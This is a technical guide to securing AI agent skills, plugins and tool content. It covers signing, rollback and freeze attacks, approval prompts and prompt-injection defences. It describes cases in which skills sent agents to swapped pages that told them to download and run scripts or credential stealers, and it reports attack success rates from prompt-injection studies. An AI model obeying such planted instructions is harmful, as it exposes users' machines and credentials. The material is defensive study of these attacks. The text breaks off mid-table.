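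Digital Matters and The Hacker News found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, so Codex's changelog is the only vendor document that supports AIR's account of the fixes. Current releases of Claude Code and Codex are well past the fixed versions. Copilot users should look for the check in newer release notes. Until they find it, they can compare installed plugins with the copy their reviewer saved. Users of the other agents should reinstall any plugin installed before the fix, because an updated client may check new downloads but leave the old files in place.

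AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers who used them were not affected. It also says no marketplace can fully fix the flaw. Both statements could be true, for instance if AIR serves its own copies of plugins from repositories that outsiders can't change, but a buyer should ask how the protection works. AIR claims in its headline that millions of agents were affected. That figure describes how many people use these agents, and an attacker would first need control of a repository behind a plugin they use. This does happen, and AIR previously counted 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, although that number also comes from a company that sells the remedy.

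### Rollback and freeze

An attacker who can't forge a release can still choose which genuine release a client sees. In a rollback attack, the attacker serves an old version with a known security hole. A client that remembers the newest version it has accepted can refuse the older one. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps telling the client that its current version is the latest. The version number never goes down, so the client doesn't notice that it is missing newer security fixes.

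The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for software updates that deals with both attacks. Sigstore already uses it to send root keys to its clients. Applied to a skill marketplace, it would have four kinds of signed file:

| File | Contents | How the marketplace signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for the other files, and how many signatures each file needs | Rarely, by several people with keys kept offline |
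| Targets | The length and digest of every skill | At each release, and before the old file expires |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | At each release, and before the old file expires |
| Timestamp | The current version number of the snapshot | Automatically, perhaps once a day |

Each signed file has its own version number and expiry date. The client starts with the root it already has and fetches any newer ones. Each new root must carry enough signatures from both the old keys and the new. The client then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets file, and finally the skill. It rejects any signed file if the signatures are invalid, the expiry date has passed or the version number is lower than one it has already accepted. The snapshot also prevents an attacker from combining today's list for one group of skills with last month's list for another.

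Suppose the marketplace signs a timestamp at noon on Monday that is valid for 24 hours, and the author of the PDF-form skill releases a security fix at 3 p.m. An attacker who controls the download server can hide the fix for 21 hours by continuing to serve the noon timestamp. At noon on Tuesday the timestamp expires, and the client stops and reports an error. The expiry date also helps new clients, which have no earlier version number to compare with but will reject last month's timestamp. A client with a wrong clock loses this protection, so an attacker who can set the clock back can prolong the freeze.

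The marketplace must sign a new timestamp every day even if nothing has changed, so in practice the timestamp key has to stay on a connected server. Someone who steals only that key can keep clients frozen until their snapshot or targets file expires, because the key can't renew either file. The thief can't get clients to accept a malicious skill, because other keys sign the list of digests.

If the thief also has the snapshot key, they can raise both version numbers so high that clients reject the marketplace's genuine files as too old. To recover, the marketplace replaces the stolen keys in a new root file, and clients that see the replacement discard the version numbers they had saved for those files. A simple client that remembers only the highest version of a skill cannot recover this way. If an attacker gets it to accept version 99.0.0, somebody has to reset it by hand.

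TUF's version numbers apply to the signed lists, not the skills. If version 1.2.1 of a skill turns out to be broken, the marketplace can issue a newer list that names 1.2.0, and clients will accept the older skill. Clients that compare only the skill's own version would refuse it, so a publisher who serves such clients should re-release the old content as 1.2.2.

Four kinds of signed file are a lot of work for an author with one skill. The author could instead sign a short daily statement that gives the latest version, its digest and an expiry date, and clients could refuse to update from an expired statement. This stops a freeze in the same way. However, the key would have to be available every day, and anyone who steals that single key can sign anything.

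### What Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves to each client

Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed Agent Plugins 1.0, the format that bundles skills with MCP server settings. It specifies where each part of a plugin is located. According to Kirschner, it leaves installation, updates, permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, signatures and publisher identity to each client. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* confirms that installation, distribution and policy stay with the client. A client can therefore fully support the format while skipping nearly every step of the verification procedure.

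A valid manifest only has to contain the specification's version and the plugin's name, so to detect a rollback, a client may have to get the plugin's version from somewhere else, such as the marketplace's catalogue.

A plugin can also contain folders for particular clients, which other clients ignore. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* explains that Copilot loads custom agents, commands, rules and hooks from its own folder. Someone who tests a plugin in Codex would therefore not see any of these run, though they would all run for a colleague who installs it in Copilot. Reviewers should read every client's folder, and the digest should cover the whole plugin.

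GitHub lets company administrators block particular plugins, restrict installation to chosen marketplaces, and allow MCP servers by web address, command or name. These settings control where plugins may come from but don't check whether a permitted plugin has changed, so a company also needs digests. Allowing a server by name is weaker than allowing it by web address or command, because anyone can give another server the same name.

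#### Plugins with and without pins

In August 2026, Red Hat warned that Claude Code plugins had no version pins or content hashes, so reinstalling a plugin would fetch whatever was then on its default branch. But Anthropic states that its community marketplace pins every plugin to a specific commit. AIR had found the flaw in commit pins three months before Red Hat's article.

Red Hat's description fits many installations, but not all. Anyone can create a marketplace for Claude Code, and the catalogue entry for a plugin in a Git repository may specify a branch, a tag or a commit, but only a commit fixes the content. If the entry doesn't specify a commit, the plugin can change while the catalogue stays the same, as Red Hat describes. Until Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell, even specifying a commit didn't guarantee that the user would get that version.

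A marketplace's catalogue can also change, because users can tie it to a branch or a tag but not to a commit, according to Anthropic's documentation. Whoever controls the catalogue can replace the pins in it, so the commit pinned today may differ from the one the user approved last month. By default, Claude Code updates plugins from Anthropic's official marketplaces in the background, and the new files load at the next launch or when the user reloads plugins. Automatic updates are off by default for third-party marketplaces.

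Red Hat advises maintainers to release from tags and to point users to a tag instead of the main branch. This helps, but someone with enough access to the repository can move a tag to another commit. Maintainers should therefore protect their tags, as Red Hat recommends, and users should record the full commit hash. A team that wants complete control can host its own marketplace and pin each outside plugin there, so that members get an update only after someone on the team changes the pin.

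Claude Code's command for validating a marketplace reads only files inside the marketplace folder and looks for problems such as missing fields and invalid names, according to Anthropic. Claude Code doesn't fetch plugins from other repositories until installation, so the command can pass before anyone has downloaded them. A user might mistake the success message, "Validation passed," for the result of a security check.

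### A certificate for the whole tool configuration

Checking each plugin separately doesn't show whether an agent has gained a tool that nobody meant it to have. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that is certified to write code and run unit tests, then gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid and it keeps its access to passwords and other credentials, although it can now send data to any website.

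Zhou proposes adding a digest of the agent's complete tool list to its certificate. Each tool has an identifier, a version, a digest *h* and a set of permissions *P*, and the certificate contains

H = SHA-256(canonical list of (identifier, version, h, P) for every tool)

When the agent requests a credential, a verifier does four checks in order:

1. The certificate chain leads to a root that the verifier trusts.
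2. The digest of the agent's current tool list equals H.
3. The certificate allows access to credentials this sensitive.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

If the agent has added, removed or updated a tool, the second check fails, and the agent gets no credentials until a person or organisation authorises the new list. The agent's memories and conversations aren't part of the list, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate. Verification takes about 97 microseconds in Zhou's basic version, which uses Ed25519 signatures, and 13.8 milliseconds in a version that hides the tool list from the verifier.

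For an open-source tool, *h* is a digest of the source code, but for a closed-source tool it covers only the public descriptor, which Zhou lists as the name, version and API schema. The wallpaper tool that began uploading documents could therefore still match its digest. Zhou's list doesn't mention the description the model reads, so implementers should also make sure that *h* covers it.

The result also depends on who reports the current tool list. A compromised agent could repeat the list from its certificate and leave out the browser. The verifier should get the list from a component the agent can't control, such as a gateway that all the agent's tool calls pass through.

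Re-authorisation is likely to be the largest burden. An agent with 20 tools that each change once a month could need 20 new certificates a month, and 50 such agents would need 1,000. Someone has to review each change before signing, because a certificate signed without review provides little assurance.

### Block, warn or ask again

When a check fails, the client can block the content, warn the user or continue. Asking the user seems like a reasonable compromise, but the user often knows less than the client does. If a digest doesn't match, the user can't tell from a dialog box whether the cause is an attack. The client can settle most cases without a prompt:

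| What the client finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The bytes match the approved digest | Load them without asking |
| The bytes have changed but the version hasn't | Refuse, and tell the team |
| The signature is invalid, missing where the lockfile requires one, or from an unexpected signer | Refuse, and keep the last approved copy |
| A new version passes every check | Keep the approved version until a reviewer accepts the new one |
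| The version is older than one already accepted | Refuse, unless an administrator has requested it |
| The log or another channel doesn't answer | Install nothing new, and use the approved copy up to a time limit |
| The lockfile has no entry for the item | Ask on a developer's machine; refuse on a build server |

OpenAI made a similar choice in Codex 0.147.0, which denies network access when an update to its policy fails. Blocking also means that a broken check can stop everyone's work. A team can start with two weeks of warnings to find the false alarms, but should set the enforcement date in advance. Red Hat says that when a failed automated code check doesn't block, it becomes a warning that everyone learns to ignore. The same is probably true of warnings about skills.

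Approval prompts can lose their effect in the same way. Suppose a developer uses 30 skills, plugins and tools, each of which changes twice a month. A client that prompts for approval of every change will show 60 prompts a month, or about three per working day. If we also assume that one update in 10,000 is malicious, the developer will see a malicious one about every 14 years. The rest of the time, approving without reading saves work and causes no harm.

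Teams can share the reviews instead. If 20 developers use the same 30 items, prompting each developer separately would require 1,200 decisions a month, most of them hasty. One reviewer could read the month's 60 changes in weekly batches, with urgent security fixes handled separately. The reviewer records each approved digest in the lockfile, and the other developers' clients accept it without prompting them.

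When the client does need to ask for approval, the prompt should show the edited lines, any added files, any new signer and any new permission, with invisible characters made visible. A request to approve "pdf-form 1.2.1" gives the user no basis for a decision. Before a first installation, Claude Code lists the commands, skills, hooks and servers that a plugin will add. The list shows that a hook exists, but the user still has to open the hook to see what it does.

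The approval should apply to that exact digest, signer and set of permissions. A change to any of them needs a new approval, and so does moving the plugin to a client that loads other parts of it. Moving an unchanged skill to a colleague's computer shouldn't need one if both computers use the team's lockfile.

A prompt can't protect an unattended machine. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a flaw in coding agents that let a cloned repository run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress in a trust dialog, or with no keypress on build servers. A build server should therefore accept only items in the reviewed lockfile and end the job with an error if it encounters anything else.

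## Handle content fetched or generated during a run

A lockfile can list only content that exists when someone writes it. Much of what an agent reads comes into existence or changes later:

- A remote MCP server sends its tool list when the client connects, and may send different users different tools.
- The owner of a web page that a skill tells the agent to read can edit it at any time.
- A search engine assembles new results for each query, often from pages that nobody on the team has seen.
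- A tool's output depends on the request and on what is in the database at that moment.
- A program fills a prompt template with a customer's message just before sending it to the model.

No publisher can release a digest of this text in advance, and the reviewer who approved the skill or server never read it.

### A reviewed skill with a link that changed

In June 2026, AIR, the firm that found Plugin4Shell, tested how far an agent would follow such text. It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill sent the agent to a documentation page for setup instructions, on a domain AIR controlled.

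At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, according to The Hacker News. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that skills.sh uses, marked the skill as safe. The maintainers of a popular marketplace repository accepted it within days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR.

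AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is easier to confirm, since the skill's file was still on GitHub in September. Hoppe (2026) examined the file in an independent account, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, and found no malicious line in it. The instructions read like an honest guide to a new tool, except that the documentation's address didn't belong to Google.

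AIR changed nothing in the skill's folder, so a folder digest recorded at review would have matched before and after the swap, and a signature on the skill would have stayed valid. A client that checked the files before every load would have passed them each time and then let the agent read a page that no check covered. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* warns that a trustworthy skill can become compromised when something it depends on changes.

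### Five ways to handle such content

| Choice | Suitable for | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle the linked material with the skill | Manuals and setup guides | The copy goes out of date, and reviewers have more to read | The bundled text may contain links of its own |
| Pin the linked material's digest | Text files that rarely change | Every honest edit stops the skill until someone approves it | The page may disappear |
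| Compare tool definitions at each session | Remote MCP servers | Every honest edit needs a new approval | The server's behaviour can change while the definition stays the same |
| Have the server sign each response | Replies that others will store or forward | A signing key has to stay on a connected server | The signed reply may contain a stranger's text |
| Treat the material as data that may not give orders | Emails, search results and error reports | The agent can't follow legitimate instructions in it | The model may obey it anyway |

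#### Bundling and pinning

Bundling the setup guide with the skill would have stopped AIR's swap if the client had also blocked other pages. Bundling adds little overhead in Claude's products, because a file takes up no context space until Claude reads it. Skills that run through Anthropic's API have no network access, so they have to include whatever files they need. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer.

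A bundled guide should match the version of the software it describes and include an exact version and digest for any package in its install instructions for the agent.

Pinning works best with plain text files, since an ordinary web page may contain a date or an advertisement that changes its digest on every visit. A scan on skills.sh shows how common unpinned links are even in well-meant skills. It gave a warning for an "unverifiable external dependency" to a skill that reads a README from Anthropic's own GitHub repository. The address contains the branch name "main". The skill's author could put a commit hash there instead and record the file's digest:

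```yaml
sdk-helper:
  linked:
    - url: https://raw.githubusercontent.com/<owner>/<repository>/<commit>/README.md
      sha256: <digest>
```

The client then has to fetch the file once, compare the digest and give the model those same bytes. An audit page for skills.sh's *claude-agent-sdk* (2026) describes another skill, whose script fetches and hashes the skill's source pages to detect changes. This check helps the skill's author notice outdated instructions, but it protects a user only if a mismatch keeps the page from reaching the model.

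Some tools report a mismatch and continue. When a publisher moves a version tag to a different commit, Astro's skill installer, rosie, records a serious warning but doesn't block the update, because the new commit may be a security fix. Continuing after a mismatch is risky for linked instructions, because an agent can act on the new text seconds after reading it.

#### Remote tool definitions

A client can detect a rug pull in a remote server's tool definitions by comparing each definition with the approved one at the start of every session. It should repeat the comparison whenever it receives a new tool list. It should also request a fresh list now and then in long sessions, because servers don't have to announce changes.

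Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list. A server may offer an administrator ten tools and a colleague only six, so their digests of the full list would differ even though neither received anything unusual.

A client that refuses a new version of a skill can keep using the approved copy. Refusing a changed definition of a remote tool is more disruptive, because the old definition may describe an interface that no longer exists. The agent may then have to work without the tool until someone reviews the change. A team that can't accept such interruptions should ask the operator for a versioned address or run its own copy of the server.

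### What a signed response proves

HTTPS shows that the client reached the right host and that nobody altered the reply on the way. A signature on the response itself remains useful after the connection closes. Whoever receives the reply through a company gateway, or reads it a month later in an investigation, can still check that it came from the server.

The signature should cover the request, the reply, the time, and a fresh random value from the client. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old reply. For example, a server might truthfully sign "invoice 1043 is unpaid" on Monday, and an attacker could present the same reply on Friday to get the agent to pay the invoice again.

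Suppose an assistant asks a mail server for new messages and the server signs its reply. In one message, a stranger tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The signature is valid because the genuine server delivered exactly what it had received. But it only proves who delivered the email, which is no reason to do what the stranger asks. The same applies to the error reports in the billing project, because outsiders write parts of them.

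Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing every tool result and linking the results in a chain. After each call, the system computes a new digest from the old one:

H(new) = SHA-256(H(old) ‖ signature on the request ‖ result)

The symbol ‖ means the values are joined. If someone later inserts a false line such as "the user is an administrator" into the agent's history, the recomputed digests won't match. But the hostile email would enter the chain as the real result of an authorised request, and every digest would be correct. Rajagopalan and Rao rely on other checks to limit what the agent does with the email.

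Search results have weaker evidence behind them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four offer source citations for retrieved text. But the model generates the citations, and none of the companies cryptographically protects the link between a citation and its document. A client can save each retrieved page with its digest and the retrieval time. This record doesn't make it safer to follow instructions on the page, but it lets an investigator see what the agent read if the page later changes.

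### Prompts filled from templates

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the finished prompt as

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

where T is the template, C is outside content and f(I) is the instruction that the application builds from the user's request I. Only T exists when a team releases the application. Suppose the template is "Summarise this complaint in two sentences: {complaint}". The team can review and pin that line, but the finished prompt will have a different digest for every complaint.

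The application can instead record digests of the template, each value and the finished prompt, and store the values privately. An auditor with access to the values can then fill in the template again and confirm that the program added nothing else. The record doesn't show whether the complaint contained a hostile instruction.

The program should insert each value once and never search the inserted text for more placeholders. Otherwise a customer could write "{internal_notes}" in a complaint and make the program add the company's notes to the prompt. Short fields also need length limits. A name field that accepts 5,000 characters has room for detailed instructions, which reviewers may overlook because they expect the field to contain only a name.

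### How the source gets lost

A client may know that one file has a valid signature from the team and that another came from a stranger. It then joins both texts and sends them to the model as one sequence of tokens. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a standard transformer computes an attention score

q · k / √d

where q and k are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens' internal representations and d is the length of each list. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formula has no term for where a token came from. The model can only infer the source from the text itself, including any markers around it. Writing "verified" above the trusted file doesn't solve this, because the stranger can write "verified" too.

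#### Signed labels around each part

One response is to make the markers hard to forge. *A2AS* (2025) describes a security framework that puts a short hash of details such as the prompt's origin and content in the tags around a user's prompt. Software checks the hash before the model processes the prompt and can reject the prompt if the hash doesn't match. To stop forgery, the hash has to depend on a secret key, as an HMAC does.

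*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses signatures instead. The application divides the prompt into segments, labels each one with its type, source, time and trust rating, and signs each segment together with its label. It needs to sign fixed instructions only once, but signs user text for each request. A gateway checks all the signatures and rejects the entire prompt if any fails. The model then receives the labels and an instruction never to obey text marked "untrusted".

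Peh tested this with restaurant reviews that ordered the model to output a rating of 100:

| Model | Successful attacks without labels | With labels and the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

Signing and checking took about 2 milliseconds per request. The good results came from the labels and the extra instruction, which led the models to ignore the orders in the hostile reviews. The signatures didn't contribute, because the reviews were validly signed as untrusted text and the gateway let them through. The signatures did matter in a separate test, which Peh ran once, where the gateway rejected a review containing a forged "trusted" segment.

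Zero successes in 300 independent attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%, and these attempts were very similar to each other. Peh didn't test attacks hidden in retrieved documents or attacks that exploit templates, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a skill's linked page.

#### Labels inside the model

Zhang and colleagues changed the model so that it no longer has to infer the source from the text. The application assigns every token one of four labels: operator, the model's own output, user or otherwise permitted content, and untrusted content. The model receives the label as part of each token's representation, and the attention score gains a term B that depends on the two labels:

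q · k / √d + B(label of the reading token, label of the token being read)

B starts at zero for most token pairs, but at a large negative number, −δ, when a user token or one of the model's own tokens attends to an untrusted token. This multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ), or about 1/22,000 if δ were 10, before the model scales the weights to add up to 1. The application assigns the label, so an attacker can't change it by rewriting a hostile email.

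The researchers retrained four small open models in two stages, first on ordinary tasks with labels and then on examples with injected instructions. For Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Test | Original model | Same attack training, no labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks like those in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack, a new set of tasks | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
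| DataSentinel, another new set | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor, maths problems | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, an attack tuned against the model | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, another tuned attack | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Much of the improvement came from training alone. The labels helped most against NeuExe, for which the attacker had full access to the model. When the researchers set B to zero in the finished model, attacks in the first four tests succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original. The retrained model therefore seems to have little defence if the label mechanism fails.

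The attack rates may also overstate the method's effectiveness. In the training examples, and in the held-out examples behind the table's first row, the researchers labelled only the injected instruction as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. A real application can't tell in advance which sentence of an email is the attack, so it would have to label the whole email as untrusted, and the model would then suppress the part the user wanted to know about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also suppresses legitimate retrieved text, and suggest finer labels or an additional detector.

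Their test of general usefulness used ordinary instructions, so it provides little evidence about whether the model can still summarise an untrusted web page. A judge model compared answers to 805 general requests and preferred the labelled Llama's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, which is close to equal. For Mistral-7B the figure was 42.7%, a more noticeable loss.

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) proposes enforcing signed source labels inside an existing model without retraining it. Either approach requires access to the model's internals, so someone who uses Claude or Gemini through an API would have to wait for the provider to add it.

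### Check the action as well as the text

A program outside the model can enforce a limit even when the model obeys the wrong text. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the user's request becomes a signed "root" prompt with a list of permissions. Whenever the agent derives a new prompt from it, for example to search a report, the new prompt includes signed links to its parent and to the root. Its permissions are

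allowed = parent's allowed ∩ tool's allowed ∩ organisation's allowed

denied = parent's denied ∪ tool's denied ∪ organisation's denied

A derived prompt can therefore lose permissions but never gain any. Suppose a user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, and the root prompt denies access to credentials. If a sales report contains an instruction to open the password file, the model may follow it and request the file. A checkpoint in front of the tool checks the request against the permissions and blocks it.

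The paper reports that the system detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. But it describes only representative attacks and leaves the full evaluation details for a later version, so readers can't judge how hard the test was. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system runs on.

This works only if the permissions are narrow. If the user lets the assistant send email to anyone, forwarding ten invoices to a stranger is within its permissions, and Rajagopalan and Rao say their design doesn't prevent such misuse. The user could instead allow mail only to addresses in the original request. For a skill like AIR's, the client could require approval before the agent runs anything it downloaded during the session. This would interrupt some legitimate installations, but a team can avoid most of the prompts by installing the software beforehand.

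### Who can check a signed tool call

Signatures can also cover a model's output. When a model requests a tool, the provider could sign the request so that an attacker can't alter it or forge one. The signature is useful to other people only if they can check it.

Ansari examined providers' documentation from May 2026. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, so its API can confirm that Claude produced a block when a client sends it back in a later turn. Google's similar signature for Gemini 3 also covers tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that a tool call has the right structure but doesn't sign it. Amazon keeps audit logs without signing individual calls.

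The Anthropic and Google signatures let the provider detect tampering between turns, but an outsider can't use them to verify where a call came from. If a billing agent refunds $5,000, the customer's bank can't use the signature to check whether the model requested the refund. The bank would need a public key it trusts and a signature that covers the model, the tool, the arguments and the time. Ansari found no provider that offers this. A certificate that ties each output to its exact input and model would be harder still, and Ansari estimates it will take roughly five to ten years of research.

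An agent's operator can produce evidence for outsiders without waiting for the provider. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system that records an agent's run, signs the record, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle-tree log. An auditor should be able to check the exported record with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried this yet. In tests on ten scenarios, the system recorded every expected model call and MCP tool call. It captured only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some types of event.

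This record proves only what the operator signed, and whoever holds the key can sign a false record that passes every later check. If the bank suspects the operator, it should also ask for the payment server's own signed log. The refund request should appear in both records with the same arguments and at about the same time.

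## Plan for a compromised or dishonest publisher

A publisher can sign a harmful release, and so can anyone who takes over the publisher's accounts or build system. The digests, signatures and anchors will still match, because the harmful content is exactly what was released with the publisher's credentials. Users need other ways to block such a release, and both they and the publisher need a plan for removing it.

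### TanStack: a hijacked release workflow

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker published to npm without stealing an npm password or stored token. The attacker proposed a change to the code, and an automated workflow ran it before anyone had reviewed it. That run left malicious files in a cache that the release workflow also used. Hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The attacker's code, loaded from the cache, took the workflow's short-lived login token and used it to publish directly to npm.

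The releases therefore had valid provenance attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. A client would have accepted all 84 versions even after verifying the signature, comparing the signer with the one it expected and finding the entry in the log.

Anyone who installed one of them ran a program that collected cloud keys, SSH keys, and GitHub and npm tokens. The program also looked for other packages the victim maintained, then released infected versions of them. The attack reached more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The malicious code ran on build machines at the software company Grafana Labs at 19:21, about a minute after the first release, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

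TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. Its maintainers couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. They could only mark the versions as deprecated and ask npm to delete them, which left the files installable for hours longer.

#### What the SLSA levels promise

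SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades build systems by how well they resist tampering. Several reports said the malicious packages had Build Level 3 attestations. According to SLSA's own analysis, the attestations were cryptographically valid, but the system that produced them didn't meet the requirements for that level.

| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
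|---|---|---|
| What the build system must do | Run builds on a hosted platform and authenticate the attestation | Also isolate builds from each other and keep signing credentials away from the build's own steps |
| Whom this stops | Someone who uploads an impostor package but can't build from the real repository | Also someone who uses one build to tamper with another |
| What remains possible | One build can poison another or steal its credentials | The source code or build instructions can be harmful |

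npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. The TanStack attacker used one run to tamper with another and then took a credential from it. A Level 3 system has to prevent both.

SLSA points out that a check for the expected builder would have passed because the attacker used the real one. Specifying the expected identity is still worthwhile because it blocks attackers who can't sign under that identity.

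The attacker's code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs failed. New versions appeared on npm anyway, which was a warning sign. SLSA says an alert for releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, but standard tools for checking attestations don't check whether a run succeeded. A publisher can add this alert to the program that monitors its log entries, though it won't catch every attacker. TanStack considers itself lucky that this one broke the tests, and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

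Projects on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared release workflow instead of writing their own. This removes some opportunities for tampering, but whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that uses it.

The attacker got in through a privileged workflow that outsiders could trigger, which *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* ranks as the joint most common root cause, with five cases. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned the outside components of its workflows to fixed commits. In June, GitHub restricted less trusted workflows from changing caches that other workflows use, which closes this route for other projects too.

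### Axios: a stolen maintainer account

Six weeks earlier, attackers had released two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. According to early reports, they used a stolen npm token. The lead maintainer's postmortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, confirms that the attackers got the maintainer's npm credentials but doesn't specify a token.

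The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake colleagues. During a video meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and the npm credentials on it.

The malicious releases differed visibly from normal ones in how they were published. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised Axios Npm Package Delivers Cross-platform Rat* (2026), the genuine version 1.14.0 came through trusted publishing from GitHub, whereas the attackers published 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 directly from the maintainer's account. VentureBeat (2026) explains that an old long-lived token was still valid alongside trusted publishing, and that npm used the token when both were present. A project that adopts trusted publishing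 should therefore delete its old tokens and disallow publishing with tokens.

A client that required provenance would have refused both versions. Another sign of the attack was that neither version had a matching release on GitHub, as Willison (2026) noted in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*.

Clients that required a provenance attestation would have rejected the releases that the attackers actually made, because those had none. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland is too pessimistic about these releases when it argues that provenance wouldn't have helped, on the grounds that attackers who had taken over the maintainer's session would have produced an attestation that named the right person. But the attackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account, as Datadog Security Labs reports, so they could probably have started the real workflow or created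 a matching release if clients had required either. Both checks take little effort and are worth having, but neither would stop a patient attacker with both accounts.

### Would a separate digest have stopped them?

Either attack might have failed if clients had accepted only releases whose digest a maintainer had posted through an account that the release workflow couldn't use. Nobody has tested this, so we have to reason from what each attacker controlled.

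The TanStack attacker controlled the workflow but no maintainer's account, so they couldn't have posted the digests, and clients would have refused all 84 versions. The maintainers would also have needed to compute their digests from a build on another machine. If they had copied the digests from the workflow's output, a stealthier attacker could have altered a package during a normal release, and a maintainer could have approved it unknowingly.

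Whether a second credential would have stopped the Axios attack depends on where it was kept. If the lead maintainer had kept both credentials on the same computer, the attackers could have used both. A hardware key that requires a touch is better, although malware could request the touch when the maintainer expects to approve something. If a second maintainer had held the second credential on another computer, the releases would have failed unless the attackers had also deceived that person.

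In either case only clients that checked the extra digest would have been safe, and npm doesn't look for one.

### When control changes hands

An attacker can also take over a skill without stealing credentials. Some marketplaces store only a link to a GitHub repository. When the repository's owner renames their account, the old username becomes available. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) describes how an attacker can claim that username and recreate the repository at the old address, so that the marketplace's link leads to the attacker's files.

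For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and found seven abandoned repositories that someone could take over in this way. The repositories contained 121 skills, one with more than 1,000 recorded installations. AIR counted 925 skills that somebody had actually taken over, and says this affected 134,000 agents. AIR's summary does not make clear whether criminals or its own researchers took them over.

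A registry with its own names can create the same problem. In an analysis of threats to skill registries, Nesbitt (2026) describes registries that hold a deleted name for a fixed period and then release it. If the period is 90 days, an attacker knows which day to claim the name. Older package registries began retiring deleted names permanently in response to such attacks.

Nesbitt also notes that some registries let owners rename, merge or transfer skills, and that the next update may bring a new owner, a new source repository and new permissions. Many clients install that update without asking because the user's approval was tied to the name. Clients should record the repository's numeric ID and the publisher's key. If either changes, they should treat the publisher as new and require a full review of its first release. This applies even to friendly transfers, because a statement signed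 by the old owner can identify the new owner but can't show that the new owner is honest.

### Publishers who turn harmful later

In July 2026, the attacker behind the cloned skills with 1.7 million installs started with harmless copies and waited. The originals came from an AI tool called Paperclip. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened:

- On 2 July, the attacker registered a look-alike domain and copied Paperclip's whole source code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name.
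- By 5 July, the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, and people were installing them. They were still identical to the originals.
- On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program, which stole credentials.
- On 2 August, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity.

The install count doesn't show how many people were victims, because the site doesn't count unique users, many of the skills refer to one another, and some installs happened while the skills were clean.

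The main SKILL.md files described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent opened only if Paperclip needed to be installed or started. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found nothing wrong.

The same attacker released two packages on PyPI in July, and other people spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The second package's public source code was harmless, but its release workflow downloaded a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and published that file through trusted publishing. PyPI's record of the publisher was accurate, even though the package didn't come from the public source code.

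This table shows what a client would have found in each case. The last column assumes that the client had saved a record of an earlier version.

| Case | Name | Digest in the registry | Signature or attestation | What the saved record reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
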